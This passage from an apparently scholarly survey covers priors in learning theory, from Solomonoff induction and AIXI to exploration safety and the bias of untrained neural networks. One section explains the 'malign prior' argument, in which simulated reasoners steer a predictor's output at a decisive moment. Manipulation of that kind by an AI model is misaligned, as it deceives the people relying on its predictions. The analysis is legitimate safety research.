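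This freedom creates problems. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, show that the supposedly modest probabilities of Elga and of Nielsen and Stewart can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Opinions can also fail to merge. Pomatto and colleagues consider two opinions that give every finite history the same probability and differ only about infinite sequences, which is impossible under countable additivity. An even mixture of the two gives positive probability to every event that either does, but no amount of data favours one over the other, so the mixture never merges with either. They also prove that if a forecaster may announce any opinion of this wider kind, then for every test that an honest expert is likely to pass, an ignorant forecaster can pass it too by randomising.

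Belot's opponents have the stronger argument about topology, since it is hard to see why a rational agent's probabilities should follow it. His point about what the theorems can show is stronger, and the confined learner illustrates it. Before the first toss, that learner is certain it will discover the coin's rate, but its certainty comes from a prior that excludes 0.3, and it fails. A convergence theorem describes what a system's own prior implies about its future success, so anyone else relying on the system needs independent reason to think the prior suits the environment.

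## A prior over every computable environment

A learner whose prior excludes the truth can fail no matter how much data it sees. One remedy is to exclude as little as possible. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some weight to every environment a computer program can describe, and Leonid Levin made the proposal rigorous a few years later. This prior has an unusually strong guarantee about total error, but no program can compute its predictions exactly, and researchers still disagree about what those predictions would be.

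### The mixture bound

Suppose the data are a sequence of 0s and 1s, called x. Take a list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, and so on, each of which assigns a probability to every finite sequence. Give each predictor a positive weight w_i, with the weights summing to at most one. The mixture of these predictors is

ξ(x) = Σ w_i × ν_i(x)

No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term w_i × ν_i(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, and writing L for total log loss, gives

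L(ξ, x) − L(ν_i, x) ≤ log(1/w_i)

The left side is the mixture's regret, or how much worse it has done than predictor i over the whole sequence. The right side doesn't depend on the sequence or its length. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the data and none of the predictors is true.

Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. The learner who gave weight 0.1 to a loaded coin and saw four heads had a total loss of 3.51 bits. Predicting with the loaded hypothesis alone would have given a loss of 1.66 bits. The difference is 1.85 bits, and it can never exceed log 10, or 3.32 bits, however many tosses follow.

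Solomonoff set the weights by program length. If a hypothesis needs a 100-bit program, its weight is 2^−100, and the mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 100 bits. Over a million observations, the excess averages at most 0.0001 bits per observation. If the program predicts every symbol correctly and with certainty, its loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

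The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no such bound on total loss, since it only describes what happens in the limit. But the bound does not determine when the losses occur. The mixture could predict well for years and still lose most of its 100 bits later.

### Weights from random programs

Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses as if they were code. The universal prior gives a sequence x the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

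M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum includes every program p that makes the computer print x, except those that only add unused digits to a shorter one. Each program's weight is the chance of producing it by coin tosses, which is 2^−100 for a 100-bit program. A sequence with a short program therefore gets a high probability. The length of its shortest program is its Kolmogorov complexity, and minus the logarithm of M(x) is usually slightly less than this because longer programs for the same sequence also add to M(x).

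This prior breaks the ties that make a uniform prior useless. In the puzzle with inputs 4, 8 and 11, Ebtekar and colleagues observe that a short program can select "return the input" from the first example alone. A program that selected the cubic formula before receiving all three examples would have to be longer, because it would have to contain information equivalent to the examples.

### The choice of computer

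Program length depends on the programming language, and the invariance theorem limits how much. If U and V are universal computers, some program makes U imitate V. Let c be its length. Then any sequence x satisfies

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity on the computer in question. The constant c doesn't depend on x, and the same bound holds in the other direction with its own constant, the length of a program that makes V imitate U. Over an ever longer sequence, the difference per symbol therefore shrinks to nothing. The prior based on U also gives every sequence at least 2^−c times the probability that the prior based on V gives it, so a learner using U never falls more than c bits behind one using V.

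A constant whose effect vanishes in the limit can still determine a learner's predictions from limited data. Suppose c is 1,000 bits and the learner has seen 200 binary symbols. A hypothesis that predicted every symbol with certainty has gained 200 bits on one that gave each symbol a probability of one half. If the choice of computer put the first hypothesis 1,000 bits behind at the start, it is still 800 bits behind.

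Even a constant of one bit can matter. Suppose U gives a weight of about 1/1,024 to "1s forever", and its other programs for long runs of 1s add little. Define V as follows. If a program starts with 1, V runs the rest of it exactly as U would. If it starts with 0, V prints a hundred 1s and then 0s forever. V is universal and needs only one extra bit to imitate U. After a hundred 1s, a learner using U is almost certain that the next symbol is another 1, while a learner using V assigns a 0 about a thousand times the probability of a 1. If a 1 appears, it rules out the programs that predicted a 0, and the two learners agree from then on.

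The designer of V could have chosen any other rule for the opening symbols, or given the favoured rule more weight by requiring a longer code for imitating U. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that universal priors can distribute their weight in any way over sequences of a given finite length. V seems contrived, but that judgement doesn't come from the data, just as it didn't for the contrived family of cubics.

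Defenders of the universal prior usually reply that the differences disappear as data accumulate. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions of any two universal priors converge with probability one to the true probabilities. Sterkenburg adds that every pair still has individual sequences on which their predictions never converge.

### Putnam's argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. He argued that a universal method of induction should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He then proved that no method can meet both requirements.

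For any computable predictor p, a program can build a binary sequence one symbol at a time by running p on the symbols so far and adding whichever symbol p gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is therefore computable, but p never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least n bits over the first n symbols. The program that builds the sequence consists of p's code and a short loop, and it predicts every symbol with no loss.

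The resulting pattern can be very simple, as it is for the open learner from the coin example, which starts at 0.5 and then follows the observed share of heads. Here 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails. The learner first gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second symbol is 1. This brings the probability back to 1/2, so the third symbol is 0, and the sequence keeps alternating forever. The alternation is easy to notice, but this learner's prior covers only rates of heads, so its predictions just get closer to one half.

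Making the predictor more sophisticated doesn't help. A computable mixture can't contain the program for the sequence constructed to defeat it, because the mixture bound would then cap its loss on that sequence, but the loss grows without limit. Adding the program creates a new computable mixture, and the same construction produces a new sequence that defeats it.

Solomonoff and Levin avoid the contradiction by giving up computability. No program can list all and only the computable predictors, because it would first have to determine which programs eventually return an answer, and Turing proved that this is impossible in general. Levin therefore widened the list to include programs that may stop printing partway through, and a computer can list all of these. As a result, the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 may sum to less than one, with the missing share belonging to programs that have stopped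 printing.

A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that print x. This total can only rise, but a prediction is a ratio, such as M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). The estimates of both parts keep rising at unknown rates, so the estimated ratio can go up or down. It eventually converges, but no procedure can determine in general how close it is to the true value.

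Anyone using the prior therefore has to stop the computation at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if the stopping rule is computable, the resulting predictor is computable too, and Putnam's argument defeats it. If the rule is not computable, nobody can follow it. The need to approximate also weakens the reply that differences between computers wash out. The prior's advocates answer the charge of incomputability by pointing to computable approximations, and the charge of arbitrariness by pointing to convergence. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that they cannot rely on both answers, because two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions.

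### Does it justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations. The universal prior favours short programs and has a strong guarantee, so its supporters often present it as a mathematical justification of the razor. In March 2026 Sterkenburg argued that it provides neither that justification nor a universal method.

His argument about method follows from Putnam's. If a prior must both cover all computable patterns and be computable, Solomonoff's prior fails, even if it is the best available compromise between the two. If computability is not required, a plain mixture of all the computable predictors would also converge on every computable pattern, and its probabilities would be ordinary ones with no missing share. It is therefore unclear what Levin's wider list adds.

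In discussing Occam's razor, Sterkenburg traces the guarantee to the positive weight that the prior gives every predictor. The proof of the mixture bound uses only that property, and not the greater weight of shorter programs. He also draws on an earlier theorem showing that many other sources of random input produce the same family of priors as a fair coin. If the coin lands 1 nine times in ten, for example, a program made of a hundred 1s is more likely to come up than one made of five 0s. Length then no longer determines weight, but the prior still has a guarantee of the same form.

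This freedom is limited because the weights must sum to at most one. In every prior over all programs, they must eventually shrink towards zero as programs get longer. But a prior can still rank the first million or billion programs in any order, and practical disputes about simplicity concern programs in that range.

Sterkenburg also rejects the more modest claim that Solomonoff induction is a "gold standard" for engineers to approximate. For any computable learning method, someone could define a universal computer and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation. So saying that machine learning is progressing toward the ideal explains little. As advice, the standard amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg thinks engineers would do better to examine the biases of their own methods.

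### Simplicity relative to what a learner has

In September 2026 Ebtekar and colleagues replied by giving up the idea of absolute simplicity, agreeing that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity in some language. They instead measure how accessible a predictor is from a learner's "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner can already consult. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a few words are enough to identify it to someone who has a copy.

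They give the universal computer a second input q that holds this background information, such as a snapshot of the web. M^q(x) is then the probability that a random program prints x when it can read q. If q contains a Python interpreter and a pretrained model, a short program can use both. This is how they address the choice of universal computer. If a learner has access to a more suitable computer, q already contains a description of it, so a program needs only a few bits to use it.

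Let p be the code of a rival predictor μ_p, which may be infinitely long. The information that p holds about the data x beyond what is in q is

MI^q(p : x) = log [ M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ]

where M^(p,q) is the universal prior with access to both p and q. This is the number of bits by which access to the rival's code would reduce the universal predictor's loss. Their regret theorem is

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c

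where c depends only on the reference computer. In words, a rival can beat the universal predictor only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data that the learner lacks, apart from a constant. The proof is short. A universal predictor with access to p can run p, so it does at least as well as p up to a constant. Giving it q as well costs at most another constant. So the rival's lead over M^q is at most the lead that M^(p,q) has over M^q, which is MI^q(p : x) by definition.

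Suppose x is the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses. A rival whose code happens to contain those results has no loss, while M^q typically loses about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows this gap because the rival's code holds about 1,000 bits of information about x. Another rival's code might contain a million random digits unrelated to x. The original mixture bound would allow that rival to lead by more than a million bits because its code is so long, but the new theorem limits it to a small lead because those digits carry almost no information about x.

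A second theorem shows why engineers cannot simply write better-informed rivals. If an r-bit program generates the rival's code from q, with or without random numbers, the code's expected information about x is at most r bits plus a constant. An engineer can pass on information she has, or get lucky, but cannot expect a short procedure to create more. Ebtekar and colleagues also warn that a larger q isn't always more useful. Jorge Luis Borges's imagined library of every possible 410-page book would contain next year's newspapers, but directions to the right book would be as long as the book.

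This reply improves on the original theory by replacing an arbitrary choice of language with the code and data engineers have, which they can describe. It still does not justify Occam's razor. A prior that puts half its weight on M^q and half on the rule "a hundred 1s, then 0s forever" satisfies the same theorem with one bit added to the constant, but after a hundred 1s it makes the same odd prediction as V. So the guarantee still comes from the breadth of the prior, as Sterkenburg argued about the original version. Ebtekar and colleagues say that a suitable reference computer makes their constants small, but someone has to choose that computer.

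The theorem compares predictors but doesn't guarantee that any of them will be accurate. If the data have no pattern that q and a short program could reveal, M^q predicts badly, and so does every realistic alternative. Two learners with different background information can also make different predictions, and the theorem limits only the total loss, not how long they disagree about a particular question.

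Computing time is the largest omission. M^q has unlimited time, so a pattern is easy for it if a short program produces the pattern, even if finding that program would take longer than the age of the universe. Suppose a sound cipher generates a stream of digits from a secret 128-bit key. The program is short, so the universal predictor would lose little more than 128 bits plus the length of the cipher's code. A real learner would have to search about 3 × 10^38 keys, and it would predict no better than chance until it found the right one.

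Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between time and data but leave it to other work. They remark that perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with unlimited computation. They suggest that an AI system can aim for their bound when it has far more computing power than the rival predictor needs. Other researchers have trained networks to imitate time-limited versions of Solomonoff induction, but the theorem doesn't show how well such a network will predict.

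### Could simulated reasoners dominate the prior?

The prior contains every program, including some that simulate entire worlds. In a 2016 blog post the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this could make its predictions "malign", meaning that intelligent beings inside those simulated worlds could manipulate them. Imagine a civilisation that somehow has access to the universal prior and uses it to predict what a camera will record, so that it can make important decisions. Christiano's argument then has six premises:

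1. Short programs can generate whole universes.
2. Some of these universes produce intelligent beings with goals.
3. Some of those beings realise that civilisations elsewhere rely on the universal prior, and want to influence their decisions.
4. They work out how a short program might read data out of their universe, and arrange for that data to match what the camera has recorded so far.
5. Together, the programs that read out this data have more weight than the programs that describe the camera's real surroundings.
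6. At an important moment the beings change the data, and the prior's prediction changes with it.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) supports the first two premises with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows very simple rules and produces very complex behaviour. On this argument, a very short program can produce a universe with sophisticated inhabitants, because they develop as the rules run and the program doesn't need to describe them.

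The argument depends most on its fifth premise. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the civilisation's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria, and quotes a calculation by Wei Dai. A program for the real camera data has to specify Predictoria's laws of physics, its starting conditions and a pointer to the right place. A program for the manipulated data has to specify the same things for Adversaria, with the pointer leading to one of its simulations of Predictoria. If the two universes have the same laws and equally simple starting conditions, and the pointers are equally long, the programs have equal weight. If Adversaria runs a trillion such simulations, the programs for the manipulated data together have a trillion times the weight of the program for the real data.

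That figure depends heavily on the pointers. Picking out one of a trillion simulations takes about 40 bits, and the combined weight of all pointers into Adversaria cannot exceed one. If the pointer to the real camera takes only 10 bits, then with everything else equal, the simulations can outweigh reality by a factor of at most 2^10, or about a thousand. The argument therefore works only if specifying a real location takes many bits.

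Wyeth gives a reason to think they are. Solomonoff's prior doesn't assume that the data reach a thinking being on a planet. The data could come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so a program for the real camera needs extra bits to rule those places out. Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only decision-makers, so programs for their simulations don't need extra bits for much of this information. Wyeth had earlier thought that if the prior gives simulations substantial weight, its users should too, and the simulations wouldn't count as an attack. This asymmetry changed Wyeth's mind, because people who build a predictor know that it is in their own universe, and the prior doesn't include that knowledge.

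Critics have attacked several of the other premises. One objection to the fourth is that beings inside a program cannot observe which parts of their universe the program prints, so they cannot target the right output rule. Christiano answers that they don't need to know the rule, because they could place suitable data wherever a simple rule might read it. He thinks that even if they covered only a tiny fraction of the possible rules, this fraction would be far larger than the fraction that happens to read out a particular camera, though neither side has counted the rules.

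The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects to the third premise. The manipulators live in a computable universe but the prior is not computable, so they would have to understand it well enough to control it with far less computing power than its users need to run it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, since different algorithms often solve the same problem with very different efficiency. This doesn't seem to answer the objection, because no algorithm computes the universal prior exactly. But the manipulators might need only a rough idea of what it predicts.

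Wyeth adds that life in Adversaria has to evolve fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes many bits. Its inhabitants also have to care a great deal about other universes, control a lot of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with other would-be manipulators. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

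The mixture bound limits the predictor's total loss, but it doesn't prevent a wrong prediction at a crucial moment. Suppose the program for the real camera data is 500 bits long, and the manipulated programs together have 2^20 times its weight. At the crucial moment, they and the real program make different predictions. The mixture gives the correct prediction a probability of about one in a million and loses 20 bits, which brings its total loss from about 480 bits to about 500, the most the bound allows. The manipulated programs then drop out, but the civilisation has already acted on the wrong prediction. Wyeth argues that manipulation should fade as the predictor passes many important moments without interference, although this could take many years. Wei Dai replies that the simulators could keep restarting from the latest real observations, so their share of the weight wouldn't shrink.

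David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks a more general argument works without Solomonoff's prior. Anyone who builds a learner, though, has to limit the running time of its programs. One commenter on Wyeth's post proposes a version of Solomonoff induction with such a limit, which keeps a mixture bound relative to every program that runs fast enough. Another replies that the limit would usually exclude an accurate simulation of our universe too. The learner would then have to rely on faster programs that predict well without simulating everything, and some of those might be reasoners with goals. The bound wouldn't rule this out, since such a program could predict accurately until it reached a decision worth influencing.

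## Agents that choose their own evidence

The convergence theorems describe a learner watching events it cannot affect. An agent also acts, and its actions determine what it sees next. A doctor who wrongly believes a medicine is harmful will not prescribe it, so will never see it work. A prior's influence fades only if the data can distinguish between rival hypotheses, but an agent's prior affects which data it collects.

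The theorems still apply to an agent in a limited way. A policy is a rule that maps everything the agent has seen so far to its next action. Once the policy is fixed, a Bayesian agent whose prior gives the true environment positive weight will eventually predict the results of its own actions correctly. The theorems do not guarantee correct predictions about actions the agent never takes. The merging theorem also requires two agents to observe the same events, but agents with different priors may act differently and therefore observe different events.

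### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined the universal prior with decision-making in an idealised agent called AIXI. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior is a mixture over all environments ν that a program can describe:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w_ν × ν(percepts | actions)

Here a percept is an observation together with its reward, and w_ν is positive for every environment. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected value under the mixture. The value of a policy from step t onwards is

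V = E[ Σ γ_k r_k ] / Σ γ_k,  with both sums over k ≥ t

where r_k is the reward at step k and γ_k is the importance of that step to the agent, which usually falls with time. Dividing by the sum of the γ_k keeps values between 0 and 1, so a policy that earns 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. Theorists use it to study how a Bayesian agent would behave if its prior excluded no computable environment and its computing power were unlimited.

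### The dogmatic prior

Suppose an agent can stay where it is, which gives a reward of 0.5 per step, or leave. Leaving would in fact give a reward of 1 per step, but the agent assigns a weight of 0.6 to the hypothesis that leaving never gives any reward, and 0.4 to the truth. The expected reward for leaving is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 per step, which is less than the 0.5 for staying, so the agent stays.

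It then receives 0.5, as both hypotheses predicted. The likelihoods are equal, so the weight of the false hypothesis stays at 0.6. After a million steps the agent predicts its own rewards perfectly but is still wrong about the reward for leaving. Another agent that starts with a weight of 0.4 on the false hypothesis values leaving at 0.6. It leaves, receives 1, and discards the false hypothesis after one step. Neither agent ruled out the truth, and their priors differed only modestly, but their beliefs and rewards never converge.

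*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a universal prior can have the same effect for any computable policy π. The proof defines an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. The new prior gives this environment weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2, where ε is any small positive number. This "dogmatic" prior is still universal because ξ includes every computable environment. While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and ξ make identical predictions, so their relative weights never change.

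With ε = 0.1, the punishing environment has 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91 per cent, of the total weight. The agent therefore expects a reward of at most about 0.09 from departing from π, even if every other environment would give the maximum. It will follow π as long as it expects more than 0.1 a step from doing so. If π guesses binary digits and gets only every third one right, the agent does worse than it would by tossing a coin.

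This prior would be almost harmless for pure prediction. It gives every sequence of percepts at least 1/20 of the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss can exceed that of ξ by at most 4.3 bits. An agent that uses the prior to choose actions, however, can lose half the available reward at every step indefinitely. The choice of universal computer changes a predictor's total loss by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's behaviour has no such guarantee.

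### What the result means for optimality

Researchers had described AIXI as optimal in several senses, and the dogmatic prior undermines these claims. One claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable environments are considered. For any policy and any rival, some environment gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever, starting when the two first choose differently. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot do at least as well in all of them.

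Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence as a policy's average value across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. If the measure uses a different prior, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to 0 while other policies score close to 1. Under some universal prior, even a policy of doing nothing gets almost the highest score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative standard of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of universal computer.

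These proofs show that bad universal priors exist, but they don't show that a sensible designer would pick one. A computer that produces a dogmatic prior has the policy π written into it, and Leike and Hutter call such a computer unnatural. They consider ruling out these machines by requiring short translations to and from a standard computer, but someone would then have to choose the standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture, so the problem does not depend on the mixture being in the class. Laurent Orseau had earlier shown that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments.

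The lasting influence of the prior is most worrying where some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose the agent in the first example could return after a bad result, and counts each step as γ times as important as the one before. Leaving for one step is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × γ × 0.5, because after a disappointing step the agent goes back to earning 0.5. This exceeds 0.5 whenever γ is above 1/3, so even a fairly impatient agent would try it. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents become optimal in a class of environments where every situation remains reachable, if the agents look further and further ahead.

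### Making the agent explore

One remedy is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the first example, the agent has a 0.4 probability of drawing the true hypothesis, in which case it leaves. If it draws the false one, it stays, learns nothing and draws again later. The chance that it has not left after ten draws is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent.

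In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove that, for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's value and the best value available from its current position tends to zero. If the agent can recover from mistakes and its discounting meets some mild conditions, its regret per step also tends to zero. Regret is the total reward the agent gives up compared with one that knew the environment from the start.

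The main drawback of this guarantee is that it measures optimality from the agent's current position, so an agent can satisfy it even after a permanent loss. If leaving really does yield no reward forever, the Thompson sampler will still almost certainly leave, and it then counts as optimal because none of its available actions is better than any other. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an agent with such a guarantee has to explore every trap in case it contains something valuable.

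Thompson sampling can also waste effort where nothing is dangerous. In a version of one of their examples, an agent chooses among 101 levers. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the remaining 99 pay nothing. Over 100 pulls, a Bayesian agent keeps pulling the first lever and gets a total of 1 less than if it had always pulled the best one. The Thompson sampler never pulls the first lever, because that lever is not the best in any environment the sampler might draw. It tries the others one by one and loses about 50 on average. The Bayesian agent never learns which lever is best, but searching would on average have lost more reward than it gained.

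Designers can instead force the agent to explore. The simplest method is to have it act at random now and then, for example with probability 1/t at step t. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that such an agent can miss features of the environment that appear only at increasingly rare moments. If an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent using the 1/t probability has a 29 per cent chance of not acting at random at any of them.

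More elaborate agents explore when they expect to learn something. BayesExp, designed by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, explores whenever the expected change in its beliefs exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Inq explores with a probability that rises with the expected information. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that, with probability one, Inq's behaviour becomes optimal from its current position in every computable environment, provided it plans only a limited distance ahead. Thompson sampling does not achieve this, because in some environments it keeps repeating a test that lowers its reward, less and less often but for ever.

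Cohen and colleagues then assume that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward for ever. They show that an agent with Inq's guarantee must then keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that some untested sequence of actions has become better. Any event therefore either happens eventually or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it cannot destroy itself. For instance, if each of 500 experiments carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving them all is about 0.7 per cent.

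Much of the theory of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption has left researchers badly prepared for dangerous environments. They show that an agent cannot both be guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment and stay safe where lasting harm remains possible. They do not show that every exploring agent will destroy itself.

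### Pessimism and a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give up the goal of eventual optimality. Their agent considers the environments with the highest posterior weight, including just enough of them for their combined weight to exceed a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those environments. It can also defer a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe.

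Suppose the agent believes there is a 90 per cent chance that leaving brings a reward of 1 and a 10 per cent chance that it brings nothing for ever. An ordinary Bayesian agent would leave. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to consider both possibilities, and it stays because the worst result of leaving is a reward of 0. On its own, it is even more stuck than the agent with the dogmatic prior.

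The agent can lose its fear by deferring to the mentor. At each step, it draws an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates what the mentor would earn there. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. If it is sure that the mentor would leave, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, it defers about 22 per cent of the time. When it defers, the mentor leaves, the agent sees a reward of 1, and its fear disappears. If the mentor would always stay, the agent may earn 0.5 for ever.

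Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. They also prove a safety guarantee. Consider an event that has never happened, such as some particular kind of accident. If the agent's class of environments is rich enough to describe it, the probability that the agent ever causes it first, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

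(1 − β) / w

where w is the prior weight of an environment that matches the true one until the event happens and pays nothing afterwards. This is the same kind of environment that makes the dogmatic prior harmful. Evidence cannot reduce its weight relative to the truth until the event occurs, and here that protects the agent. The designers don't need to describe the accident or even to have thought of it.

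The bound can require extreme caution. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to limit the risk to 1 per cent. The guarantee also covers beneficial events that have never happened, so the agent avoids useful discoveries its mentor has not made, as well as disasters. Calculating the agent's choices is infeasible for all but very simple classes of environments, and the performance guarantees don't specify how soon it will perform well. The method makes most sense where a competent mentor is available and a single error could be catastrophic. Even then, it replaces part of the agent's dependence on its prior with dependence on the mentor.

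### Environments that contain other learners

An agent's environment may include other agents that are learning about it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. If every player also acts optimally given its beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a negligible amount by changing only its own strategy.

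A grain of truth is hard to ensure because each player's real strategy is its best response to its beliefs about the others. The set of strategies that the players consider must therefore include the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until step t or until the other defects, then defect forever", including the one that never defects first. The best response to any prior over these strategies also has this form. If the set also includes "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response may lie outside the set.

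Even when the property holds, the priors influence the outcome. In the version without tit for tat, the players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, depending on how soon each expects the other to defect.

Putnam's argument suggests why large sets are difficult. A program that can run a predictor can do the opposite of what the predictor predicts, and here each player is trying to predict the others. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even when the program itself uses the oracle. For example, a program might ask which of its two outputs is more likely and then produce the other. The oracle can answer at random, with equal probabilities, so the two outputs are equally likely and there is no contradiction. The resulting class contains every computable strategy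 as well as the best responses that the players need. A computer can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is.

An agent whose prior contains a grain of truth still needs to explore. Leike and colleagues observe that when the players don't know the game, a Bayesian player may avoid an action it wrongly thinks is disastrous, just as the dogmatic agent does. They prove that Thompson samplers approach equilibrium in any unknown computable game. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report that the 2016 work had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian players in a known game, and they supply the missing proof.

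*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the prior to cover the agent itself. AIXI has beliefs about its surroundings but treats its own choices as separate from them. The paper's "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its actions can then be evidence about how similar agents will act.

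An agent's prior about whether a copy's choice is correlated with its own matters when the two play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the agent treats the copy's choice as independent and thinks the copy will cooperate with probability c, its expected score is 3c for cooperating and 1 + 4c for defecting, so it defects. If it thinks the copy will match its choice with probability p, its expected score is 3p for cooperating and 5 − 4p for defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 5/7. Two copies with the first kind of prior both defect, and two with the second both cooperate if p is above 5/7. After many such rounds, the agents in each pair could predict each other perfectly without ever having seen what the other prior would have led to.

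Decision theorists have long disputed whether cooperating here is rational. Defenders of defection argue that an agent's choice does not cause its copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues reply that similarities between agents are real and that a good predictor should use them. They show that a prior favouring short programs is enough to make agents believe in such similarities, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents. With a grain of truth, which they again obtain from reflective oracles, their agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs. This is weaker than responding optimally to the truth, since those beliefs can still be wrong about actions nobody takes.

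### When early experience weighs too much

All these agents update by Bayes' rule, which gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence arrives in. This is not guaranteed for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin et al., 2022) describes their tendency to fit their earliest experience too closely and then learn poorly from what follows. In one experiment, an agent trained very heavily on its first few interactions failed to recover later. In another, a newly initialised network learned well from data collected by a struggling agent, so the data were good enough but the original network could no longer learn from them.

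They periodically reset part of the network while keeping the stored experience. Performance dropped after each reset, then recovered and often rose above its earlier level. Exploration alone would not have solved this problem, because the agent had already collected the experience it needed.

A network's ability to learn can also decline more gradually, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks. With standard methods, the networks became worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. Continually reinitialising a small fraction of the least-used units preserved their ability to learn. Each new task starts from the weights left by earlier tasks, and those weights can be worse to learn from than random ones.

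## The prior in an untrained neural network

Before training, a neural network's weights are random numbers, and random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. Many researchers think this is why networks with more weights than training examples still predict well on new inputs. The tendency is well established, but its role in the success of networks is less certain, partly because the training method may add its own bias and partly because "simple" can mean several things.

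### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the input-output function that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function. In symbols, a function's prior probability, its share of random draws of the weights, is

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

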